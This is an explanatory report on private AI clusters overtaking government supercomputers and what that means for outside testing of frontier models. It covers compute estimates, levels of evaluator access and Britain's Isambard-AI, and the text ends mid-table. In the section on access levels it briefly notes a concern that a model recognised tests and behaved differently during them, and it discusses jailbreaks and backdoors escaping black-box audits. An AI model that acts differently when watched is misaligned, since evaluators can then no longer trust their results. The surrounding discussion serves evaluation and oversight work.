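# How Private AI Clusters Outgrew Government Supercomputers, and What That Did to Independent Testing

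## Computing power for AI and what independent testing requires

Until the early 2020s, governments owned the largest computers suited to artificial intelligence (AI). Companies now own most of that capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 large AI machines, in which companies' share of computing power rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Governments still want to know what the most capable models can do and how people might misuse them, and they do not want to rely only on what developers tell them.

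A government trying to test one of these frontier models can run short of computing power, access to the model, or people who know how to test it. Each shortage needs its own remedy, because more chips don't help if the developer won't share the model, and even full cooperation from the developer achieves little if nobody working for the government can design a test.

### Chips, precision and utilisation

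A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and running it consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding them. AI chips, most of them graphics processors from the American company Nvidia, do this arithmetic in bulk, using unusually fast memory and circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A teraFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s, and an exaFLOP/s is a million teraFLOP/s.

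The speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. A bank balance rounded to "15 billion dollars" takes less memory and less work to process than one recorded to the last cent. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) explain in *HPL-MxP Benchmark* that simulations in physics or chemistry mostly need 64 bits per number, while AI methods get the results they need from 32 bits or, increasingly, fewer. Developers moved most training to 16 bits in the late 2010s and have since begun moving to 8.

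The speed of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2024, depends heavily on numerical precision. Nvidia lists a peak of 67 teraFLOP/s for the chip's matrix circuits at 64 bits. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) gives 989 teraFLOP/s for them at 16 bits. Nvidia's own 16-bit figure is 1,979, but it assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, which the chip can skip. Ordinary training does not meet that condition, so 989 is the more appropriate figure.

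The gap between 16-bit and 64-bit speed is growing. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the doubling time of Nvidia's 16-bit speed at 1.27 to 1.43 years. Speed at 64 bits has recently fallen. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) gives about 40 teraFLOP/s for Nvidia's B200 chip and 1.2 for the B300, a later version of the same design that Nvidia changed to favor very low-precision arithmetic.

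Because chips differ so much, analysts often express a machine's computing power in H100-equivalents, which is its total speed divided by that of one H100. This figure means little unless the numerical precision is stated. Ten thousand of AMD's MI300X chips equal about 13,000 H100s at 16 bits and about 24,000 at 64 bits. Figures for AI-relevant computing power should use 16 bits or lower.

These are all peak speeds, which manufacturers calculate by assuming that every circuit is always busy. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that a machine achieves on real work. In training it falls well short of 100 per cent, because chips sit idle while data moves in and out of memory or across the network. Software also affects utilisation. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment by the analysts at SemiAnalysis that the MI300X was less useful than the H100 for large-scale training, despite its higher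 peak. The calculations below assume 40 per cent utilisation, a common planning figure for large training runs.

### Why the Top500 list misleads about AI

The Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, has come out twice a year since 1993. It ranks machines by LINPACK, a benchmark in which the computer solves a very large system of linear equations to 64-bit accuracy. The score is a standard count of operations, roughly two-thirds of the cube of the number of equations, divided by the time taken. It is a reasonable proxy for a machine's performance on scientific simulation but a poor one for its performance on AI.

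A newer benchmark, HPL-MxP, gives some idea of the difference. The machine does the bulk of the same calculation at 16 bits or lower, then improves the rough answer step by step until it is as accurate as LINPACK requires. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports both scores for the four fastest machines on the June list:

| Machine | Country | LINPACK (exaFLOP/s) | HPL-MxP (exaFLOP/s) |
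|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 16.7 |
| Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 11.4 |
| Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 11.6 |

LineShine ranks first on LINPACK but fourth on the mixed-precision test, HPL-MxP, because its general-purpose processors lack dedicated low-precision circuits. Pilz and colleagues give a similar example. Microsoft's Eagle, built from H100s, scores only about a quarter higher than Japan's Fugaku on LINPACK, but its peak 8-bit performance is nearly seven times as high. HPL-MxP still tests how fast a machine solves linear equations, not how fast it trains AI, and few owners have adopted it.

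The other problem with the list is that entry is voluntary. A cloud company gains little from tying up a valuable machine and its engineers to run LINPACK, and may prefer that competitors not know what it has. Some public owners also stay off the list. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names China's national laboratories and a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois among them. Eagle is the only machine in the top ten of the full June ranking that belongs to a cloud company (TOP500, 2026), and TOP500 (2026) announced in November that the top ten had not changed.

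Colossus, the machine that Elon Musk's company xAI had running by March 2025, used 200,000 chips of the H100 generation. At 67 teraFLOP/s each, their combined 64-bit peak is 13.4 exaFLOP/s, nearly five times LineShine's peak of 2.7. Colossus would probably have led the Top500 on its own benchmark if xAI had entered it, so for that generation of chips, the missing entries distort the list more than the choice of benchmark does. With the B300, the choice of benchmark matters more. A cluster of 200,000 B300s would be far better at AI, but its native 64-bit peak would be about 0.24 exaFLOP/s, too low for the current top ten.

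### How much computing a model takes

Two rules of thumb are enough to compare machines with models. The first gives the computing needed to train a model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes as one unit. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. When the model processes the token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

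Dividing by the speed a machine really achieves gives the time:

time ≈ training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Five thousand H100s at 40 per cent utilisation deliver about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so the run would take about 35 days. Colossus, at the same utilisation, would finish in about 21 hours. These figures cover a single successful run, and developers also use computing power for experiments and failed attempts.

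The second rule covers the use of a finished model:

computing per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

This rule is the forward-pass part of the first calculation. It counts only active parameters because many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token. For those models, the training formula should also count only active parameters. The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text, so it underestimates the computing needed for very long tasks.

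For a tester, having the 100-billion-parameter model read and write a billion tokens would take 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one thirty-thousandth of the training run. Utilisation is usually lower than in training because memory speed often limits it, but even at 10 per cent, one server with eight H100s would finish in about three days. The tester also needs enough memory to hold the whole model, including the parameters that are inactive for any given token. At 16 bits each, 100 billion parameters fill 200 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80. A model with a trillion parameters would need 25 H100s for its weights alone.

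The cost of an evaluation depends largely on how much test-time compute the tester allows, which is the computing a finished model uses while it works on a task. A billion tokens would cover a million short answers of a thousand tokens each, but only a hundred attempts at a long software task if the model uses ten million tokens per attempt.

### Replicating, evaluating and red-teaming

Different kinds of testing vary greatly in scale. Replicating a frontier model means training a comparable one, which takes computing power on the scale of the first formula, a vast body of training text, and engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. It doesn't require permission from any developer. A government that could do it could watch dangerous abilities appear during training, though what it learned about its own model might not hold for a company's.

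A fixed machine also loses the ability to replicate training runs faster than any other ability. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the training compute for frontier models grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, a public machine that could match the leading training run in three months would need twelve to fifteen months to match the leading run of the following year. Renting chips helps only those with large budgets. Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even for a short time, can cost more than academic researchers can afford.

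Evaluating a model means measuring what it can do, such as whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software or guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. The computing required follows the second formula and is usually a tiny fraction of what training took. The tester needs access to the model and must know how to get its best performance, since a poor score may reflect clumsy instructions or missing tools. Specialists in biology or computer security have to write the tasks and judge the answers.

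Red-teaming is a search for ways people could misuse a model or ways it might misbehave. The search could continue indefinitely because the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited. Much of the work relies on skilled people's ingenuity, and automated searches can add a need for a lot of computing power. What a red team can find depends most on how deep its access to the model goes.

### Levels of access

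*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to AI models by depth. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, or the ability to adjust the model, and white-box access gives full access to its internal workings. In practice, outside testers usually have one of five arrangements, ranging from using the public service to holding the model's weights.

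The shallowest form of access is the public API (application programming interface), a paid connection through which anyone can use a model running on the developer's machines. A tester can check how the product behaves, but only after its release, when the public is already exposed to any danger the tester finds. The developer's safeguards can hide what the model is capable of without them, and rate limits may keep the sample too small for reliable statistics. The developer can also log every question, and can change or retire the model before anyone repeats the test.

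With a pre-release API, testers can run the same test while the result can still affect the launch. Sometimes the developer also shows the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which helps a tester tell a refusal from a failure. The developer decides how long the test lasts. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They write that testers with less than three weeks can usually find obvious weaknesses but have little time to build new tests or rerun failed ones. But during a long test, the developer may keep changing the model, so the released version may differ from the one examined.

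The next level of access is a version of the model with reduced safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. If testers receive a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the training to refuse, and can switch off the classifiers, they learn what the model could do for someone who got past its protections. They can then run the same tasks on the protected version to see how well the protections work. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access because the tester sees only outputs. The developer doesn't share the weights or the design of the classifiers, and the tester has to trust that the special version is otherwise the same model.

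Permission to fine-tune lets the tester train the model further on chosen examples. This can bring out abilities that no prompt revealed, so it gives a more dependable upper limit on what the model can do. It matters most where customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves. Charnock and colleagues classify it as grey-box access, along with access to the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token. Those probabilities can greatly reduce the computing a test needs. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who sees only outputs needs thousands of runs to find it, but one who has the probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly. When testers fine-tune through an API, the developer keeps the weights and can see the training examples, which is awkward if the examples are secret or dangerous.

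A testing body that has the weights on its own machine can work without the developer watching. It can follow the model's internal activity, use gradients (measures of how each internal number affects the output) to search for inputs that break the safeguards, and repeat any test on an unchanged model years later. Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model, because the developer has published them. For other models, the developer must agree to hand the weights over, and theft or a leak could then do lasting harm. A developer can also provide white-box access without handing over the weights, by offering the same tools through a controlled interface or on its own premises. The tester then gives up privacy and independence but no longer has to supply the chips.

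*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, in which testers can query a model but not inspect its internals, as typical of current third-party evaluations. Researchers disagree about how much that limit matters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. It works on any kind of model, exposes fewer of the developer's secrets, and records how the system actually behaves. That last advantage is weaker if a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it, a concern that the evaluation group Apollo raised about Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need more than this. Charnock and colleagues cite them for the finding that black-box methods are unreliable at detecting jailbreaks (inputs that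 defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off).

The two positions are compatible, since a minimum need not be sufficient. Deeper access matters most when a tester finds nothing through an API, because that result shows only that the inputs tried did not work. Fine-tuning the model and examining its internals can make the reassurance much stronger. Deeper access would add little if the tester had already gotten dangerous help from the model. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can probably manage the security risks of deeper access with precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and supervised document rooms. They concede that some technical tools for sharing a model without exposing it are still too inefficient for large-scale use.

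Even a model's weights do not include the training data, the filters and tools that surround the model in the finished product, or the results of the developer's own tests. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat information as a separate kind of access, which a developer can grant to any degree or refuse. When METR, an American evaluation group, tested one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI assured the group that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An outside tester would need the internal reports to check such an assurance.

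## When private clusters overtook public machines, from Summit to Colossus

When companies overtook governments depends on the measure. The largest company and government machines were about the same size in late 2023, and the largest company machine was well ahead by mid-2024. Companies' share of all AI-relevant computing power probably passed half between 2020 and 2022. Companies were also training the largest models before they owned the fastest machines.

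### How Pilz and colleagues found the machines

Most of the evidence comes from the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. No comprehensive public list of AI machines existed, so Pilz and colleagues searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and ran extra searches country by country. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract names and chip counts from the results, more than 20,000 websites, and then checked the remaining 2,500 or so candidates by hand. They also drew on the Top500 and on a list of notable AI models from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and now maintains the dataset.

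To qualify, a machine had to stand on one campus, use chips suited to training AI, and reach at least 1 per cent of the speed of the fastest AI machine at the time it opened. Speeds are theoretical peaks. The search produced 501 machines from 2019 onwards and 225 older ones. Comparisons of ownership use 470 of them, because the researchers set aside planned machines, probable duplicates and doubtful reports. The machines on the list could train AI, but Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) note in *GPU Clusters*, the online version of the dataset, that many such clusters do work unrelated to AI.

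The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Pilz and colleagues calculated this by comparing the machines in it with estimates of how many chips manufacturers had made and each company had bought. It includes between 20 and 37 per cent of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4 per cent of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself. It includes 43 per cent of Meta's H100s and none of Apple's. They warn that adding one machine could noticeably change the distribution.

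The dataset probably overstates the public share, because governments announce their supercomputers and companies often don't. That makes the shift towards companies more credible, but some private machines may have opened earlier than the dataset shows or may be missing from it.

### The largest machine

Pilz and colleagues list the fastest machine in their data at successive dates:

| Date | Machine | Owner | Peak 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents (16-bit) | Power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
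|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ | 3,492 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese state | 5.95 × 10¹⁸ | 6,008 | unknown | unknown |
| June 2022 and June 2023 | Frontier | US government | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ | 14,566 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 2.43 × 10¹⁹ | 24,576 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 1.98 × 10²⁰ | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

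The US Department of Energy built Summit and Frontier for scientific research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. A footnote in the paper gives Summit ten times the speed shown here, which must be a misprint. The lower figure equals 125 teraFLOP/s, the rated speed of an Nvidia V100, for each of Summit's 27,648 V100 chips. It also fits the paper's statement that Colossus was over 50 times as fast as Summit. OceanLight's place in the table is less certain because few details about it are public, and Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to count its mainly general-purpose processors as AI chips.

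In 2023, Microsoft's Eagle drew level with Frontier in theoretical peak performance for AI. Pilz and colleagues put Eagle's 8-bit peak at 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. An H100 is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so Eagle's 16-bit peak was about 1.45 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, practically the same as Frontier's. On LINPACK, Eagle scored 0.561 exaFLOP/s, about half of Frontier's score at the time and 41 per cent of the score TOP500 lists for Frontier now. Anyone who relied on the TOP500 in late 2023 would therefore have thought the US government's best machine was still twice as powerful as Microsoft's.

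Meta's cluster had passed Frontier by June 2024, with 1.7 times its speed, but another company may well have passed Frontier sooner. A later data series from Epoch AI starts in August 2024 with a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, that had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times as many as Meta's cluster. Google could have passed Frontier while building up to that size without anyone outside the company recording it.

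The comparison may also omit a large public machine. Epoch AI's dataset includes an anonymised entry for a publicly owned Chinese machine from December 2023, with about 200,000 chips and 80 megawatts of power. Epoch AI rates the machine's existence as likely but gives no speed. If those chips were good at low-precision arithmetic, governments may have held the lead for a few months longer than the table suggests. By March 2025, Colossus was nearly 14 times as fast as Frontier.

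### The share of total capacity

Total performance across all machines is a steadier measure than the performance of the largest one, which a single new building can change. Between 2019 and 2025, companies' share of 16-bit performance doubled to about 80 per cent, while the public share fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. Pilz and colleagues give the 15 per cent figure in their full paper and 20 per cent in a shorter workshop version.

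These figures depend on how mixed ownership is counted. Some machines have both public and private owners, and others are private projects for which a government paid at least a quarter of the cost. Epoch AI counted both kinds as mixed in May 2025 and found 80 per cent private, 11 per cent mixed and 9 per cent public. It drew 1,000 random resamples to test how much the result depended on which machines were in the dataset. In 90 per cent of them, the private share fell between 69 and 87 per cent, and the public share between 5 and 16 per cent.

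According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7 each year and that of public clusters by 1.8, so the ratio of private to public computing power rose by a factor of 1.5 each year. That ratio was 40 to 60 at the beginning of 2019, so the two totals would have been equal about a year later. At those rates, the private total would be 8.7 times the public one by May 2025, which is close to the observed ratio of 80 to 9.

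The real path was less smooth. OceanLight in 2021 and Frontier in 2022 each caused a large jump in the public total, and mixed machines took some of the share that public machines lost. The private share could have passed half in 2020 and then fallen back below it for a time. This calculation can't narrow the date much further than 2020 to 2022.

### Who trained the largest models

Pilz and colleagues also checked which machines ran the 25 largest known training runs as of March 2025. All 25 models came from companies. Eighteen were American, and one came from the state-controlled oil company Saudi Aramco. The models include OpenAI's GPT-4, probably trained on a Microsoft cluster in Iowa, and Grok-3, which xAI trained on Colossus. Only the French company Mistral appears to have used a public machine, training Mistral Large on Leonardo, a European supercomputer in Italy.

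Universities had been falling behind for longer. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Besiroglu and colleagues, which found that academic institutions' share of large-scale machine-learning models fell from about 65 per cent in 2012 to 10 per cent in 2023. If the decline was steady, the share fell below half around 2015, when governments still owned the largest computers. Government ownership of those computers evidently didn't keep public researchers at the front of AI.

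Governments had hardly tried to replicate frontier models when their machines were ahead. This is a real objection to treating the point when private clusters overtook those machines as the moment governments lost the ability to do so. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Summit could have done that in under three days at 40 per cent utilisation, or in about eleven days at 10 per cent, which allows for older chips and immature software.

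Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Frontier could have delivered that in about six weeks at 40 per cent utilisation, or twelve at 20 per cent. So when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the US government owned enough hardware to train a comparable model, provided it devoted the whole machine to the task. The main obstacles were staff, know-how and priorities. Frontier was meant for scientific research, and a training run would also have needed a prepared collection of text and engineers who knew how to build a large language model.

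The objection is weaker for later models. A government that decided in 2022 to train its own frontier model could have started with a machine it already had. By 2025 it would have had to buy a much larger one, and the amount of computing power it needed was growing every few months. The early lead gave governments a valuable option, even if they never used it.

### How fast the gap has grown

Pilz and colleagues fitted separate trends to the leading machines in each sector between 2019 and March 2025. The performance of the leading private systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and that of the leading public systems by 1.9. Dividing one by the other gives 1.42, so the ratio between them grows by about 42 per cent a year and doubles roughly every two years:

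doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(2.7 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 2 years

The 90 per cent ranges are 2.5 to 2.9 for private systems and 1.6 to 2.2 for public ones. Combining opposite ends of those ranges gives doubling times from 14 months to over five years. The difference between the two rates is statistically significant, but the two-year doubling time is only a central estimate.

In March 2025 the fastest known public machine for AI was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It had 22 per cent of Colossus's performance, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents. At equal utilisation, a training run that took Colossus three months would have taken El Capitan nearly fourteen months. Colossus was about 4.5 times as fast, whereas the trend alone would predict about 1.6 times if the two sectors were level in late 2023 and the gap doubled every two years. The trend lines describe groups of leading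 machines, and Colossus was exceptional even among private ones.

Since then the private record has changed hands several times. Epoch AI lists the sites that held it:

| Date | Site | Owner | Main user | H100-equivalents (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | Anthropic, since 2026 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | Anthropic, since 2026 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 300,000 |
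| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 760,000 |

The record has doubled about every seven months, faster than the nine months that Pilz and colleagues found for leading machines in both sectors between 2019 and 2025. They projected that the leading machine would reach 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, but Meta's Prometheus was already one and a half times that size by May. El Capitan has about 6 per cent of Prometheus's computing power. This comparison mixes 8-bit and 16-bit figures, but both precisions give similar H100-equivalents for chips like these. A three-month run on all of Prometheus would take more than four years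 on El Capitan.

A data centre's total computing power may not all serve as one machine, because a company can divide it among many users and tasks. Companies can also combine sites to train a single model. Pilz and colleagues note that Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several data centres, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. A company's total computing power may therefore become a better guide to what it can train than the size of its largest data centre.

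By then few new machines were entering the TOP500. The November 2026 edition has 27 new systems, or 5.4 per cent of the list. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that this is the lowest turnover in the list's history. Shilov's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) links the low turnover to AI data centres absorbing new hardware. That is plausible, but the list is voluntary, so turnover would also fall if owners of new machines stopped submitting them. TOP500 reports that the performance needed for a place in the lower ranks still rose, so owners of ordinary supercomputers are still buying.

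LineShine's first place did little to narrow the gap in AI, since its mixed-precision score is less than half of El Capitan's. The Express Tribune (2026) reported in June that experts thought the result might reflect China's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its position in AI. The number of systems a country has on the list is also a poor guide to that position. Xinhua puts China seventh on the November list, with 18 machines to America's 163, while Pilz and colleagues found that China had the second-largest share of AI computing power, about 15 per cent.

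Clusters can also be compared by electrical power, which doesn't depend on numerical precision. The November edition of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. xAI's Colossus 2 follows with 946, and Stargate Abilene, which OpenAI uses, with 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

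El Capitan drew an average of 29.7 megawatts during its LINPACK run, and LineShine drew 42.2. Epoch AI instead estimates the most power a site's hardware could draw. Pilz and colleagues found that peak power is typically about 1.5 times the average that owners report to the Top500. With that correction, New Carlisle has about 16 times the power capacity of LineShine and 23 times that of El Capitan. New Carlisle would still have many times the capacity of either machine if its estimate were off by a factor of 1.4.

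### Why companies pulled ahead

Companies spent far more than governments did. Colossus was about 14 times as fast as Frontier at 16-bit precision and cost nearly 12 times as much. Pilz and colleagues put El Capitan's hardware cost at $600 million, less than 9 per cent of the cost of Colossus, for 22 per cent of the performance. On these figures, the US government got more than twice as much AI performance per dollar from El Capitan as xAI got from Colossus.

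The figures are rough. Pilz and colleagues estimated the cost of Colossus from chip prices, and think such estimates are usually within a factor of three. National laboratories also get large discounts, reportedly close to 50 per cent for Summit's chips. But even if El Capitan's cost were doubled to remove a discount of that size, it would still deliver slightly more performance per dollar than Colossus. There is no sign that the government bought the wrong kind of machine in El Capitan, only that it bought a much smaller one.

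The prospect of selling AI attracted the money for private clusters. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle that began in the early 2020s, when products such as GPT-3 and GitHub's programming assistant Copilot showed that large models had commercial uses. Investors paid for larger clusters, the clusters produced better models, and those models brought in more users and more investment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) follows the cycle after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. By May 2026, worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year.

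Revenue had begun to catch up with some of that investment. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year, more than 80 times the cost of El Capitan's hardware. A public laboratory depends on a legislature for its budget, and a faster machine does not bring in customers who will pay for the next one.

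Companies also have a reason to keep building after they have enough computing power to train a model, because each additional user of their products requires more. A technology company may build dozens of large machines, while governments usually build a handful for research. This helps explain why the private share of total capacity passed half before any recorded private machine clearly outperformed Frontier.

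Chip design also contributed, though it explains the growth of AI machines in general better than the gap between El Capitan and Colossus. AI was easier to speed up than general-purpose computing because many circuits can work on a matrix operation at once. Pilz and colleagues compare the 2.5-fold annual growth of leading AI machines with that of the Top500, where one study found that the fastest machine's 64-bit performance grew only 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023. A government that buys machines for 64-bit simulation benefits less from improvements in AI chips. LineShine is an extreme case, and Frontier is a milder one. Meta's 2024 cluster needed about the same power as Frontier and a third fewer chips, but it was 1.7 times as fast at 16 bits, partly because its chips were a generation newer.

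### Owning a machine and using one

All these measures count who owns the machines, but a government can use computers it doesn't own, as leading developers already do to train frontier models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

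Governments also rent computing power from private companies. In 2024 Microsoft set up a machine in Iowa, cut off from the internet, where American intelligence agencies can use a generative AI model. Epoch AI's dataset counts it as private because Microsoft owns it. The public share of ownership therefore understates how much computing power public bodies can use, though nobody has measured by how much.

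Governments could also have rented capacity, at least in principle. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had by then sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s, so El Capitan's 44,000 H100-equivalents were about 0.2 per cent of the total. A government that needed a few hundred chips for evaluations would have been a very small customer.

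Replicating a frontier model, unlike testing one, takes a large block of connected chips for months. A government would have to compete for those chips with developers who are signing contracts for several gigawatts at a time. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026 as supplies tightened, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing power faster than the world total has grown. If that continues, they could take up most of the remaining capacity within a few years. Renting can make up for a government's low share of chip ownership when it wants to test a model, but is poorly suited to training a rival one.

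Location also matters if a government wants the machine under its own law. Pilz and colleagues found about 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States in March 2025 and 50,000 in the European Union, a quarter of what xAI had in Colossus. The true totals are several times higher because the dataset has low coverage. But Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be important in supercomputing, have only marginal shares. Their governments can rent machines abroad if they are willing to run the work there.

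### What governments can no longer see

When governments owned the largest machines, the size of those machines was public information. TOP500 still lists El Capitan's 11,340,000 processor cores and its power draw to the nearest kilowatt. Eagle is the only machine in the top ten with no power figure listed. Most private clusters do not appear on the list, and Pilz and colleagues warn that governments increasingly lack data on how much AI infrastructure their countries contain.

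Much of what outsiders now know about private clusters comes from indirect evidence. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that Epoch AI built from satellite images, public permits and other open sources. Where the number of chips is unknown, Epoch AI's researchers may estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible on the roof or beside the building, then convert that power into computing capacity. The method works best on very large sites, which are hard to hide. In the method note for *Largest AI Data Center*, its list of record-holding sites, Epoch AI estimates that the sites it tracks held 26 per cent of the world's AI computing power in March 2026. It thinks it has probably missed few sites larger than those it found.

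A government could learn much more than that because it can compel companies to answer. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report the performance of their largest machines and the total extent of their infrastructure, and use intelligence agencies to estimate other countries' capacity. These reports would show how much a company could train, but not what it was training or how capable the result was.

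Pilz and colleagues also argue that officials may find it harder to follow gains in capability as they happen, because government and university laboratories now have a supporting role in frontier AI and companies are often less open about their research. Academic researchers used to provide some of the independent scrutiny, but many now work with smaller, less powerful models because they cannot afford access to large clusters. Those models may lack the abilities or dangers that a government most wants to know about.

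## What Isambard-AI and other public machines can train and run

Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public computer, opened fully in Bristol in July 2025. The government paid for it and the University of Bristol runs it. Frontier and El Capitan also have to run 64-bit simulations, but Isambard-AI was built for AI from the start, so it gives a fair idea of what a government can do with its own machine.

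### A public machine built for AI

Isambard-AI has 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 superchips, each of which combines a general-purpose processor with an H100. Its computing power at 16-bit precision is about 5,450 H100-equivalents, an eighth that of El Capitan and less than 1 per cent that of Meta's Prometheus. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* gives the price as £225 million. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024), in *Isambard-AI*, expected the total, including electricity and staff, to pass £300 million over five or six years.

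The electricity supply determined Isambard-AI's size. McIntosh-Smith and his team first proposed 3,000 chips. The government then asked for the largest machine that the university's 5 megawatts could support, and the suppliers fitted 5,448 chips within that limit. Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 200 times as much power.

The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* says the project went from concept to operation in under two years, compared with the usual three to five for a machine of this scale. The full system still opened later than its target date of 30 September 2024, which is given in the university's *Schedule 4*, a project description from the grant agreement. If the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold each year, it roughly tripled between the target date and the opening.

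Isambard-AI ranked 11th on the Top500 in November 2025 and 15th a year later, according to Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (2026). Its hardware had not changed. In April, a minister gave the same number of chips as at launch (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The government and the university both advertise 21 exaFLOP/s of AI performance for Isambard-AI. That is the peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, and it includes a gain from skipping zeros that ordinary training doesn't get. Without that gain, the machine's 5,448 H100s reach about 10.8 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits and 5.4 at 16. Estimating the length of an ordinary 16-bit training run from the advertised speed therefore gives about a quarter of the correct time.

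### Who gets time on it

Anyone can use the machine for free if a committee of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, approves their project. Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, reports that it runs at more than 90 per cent of capacity. About three-quarters of the time goes to academic research and a quarter to companies, most of them small.

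UKRI awards time in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* and the University of Bristol's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describe the main routes. Start-ups can also get time through the government's Sovereign AI fund, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The last two columns of the table below convert the largest award on each route into time on the whole machine and training compute at 40 per cent utilisation.

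| Route | Meant for | Largest award (GPU-hours) | Time on whole machine | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
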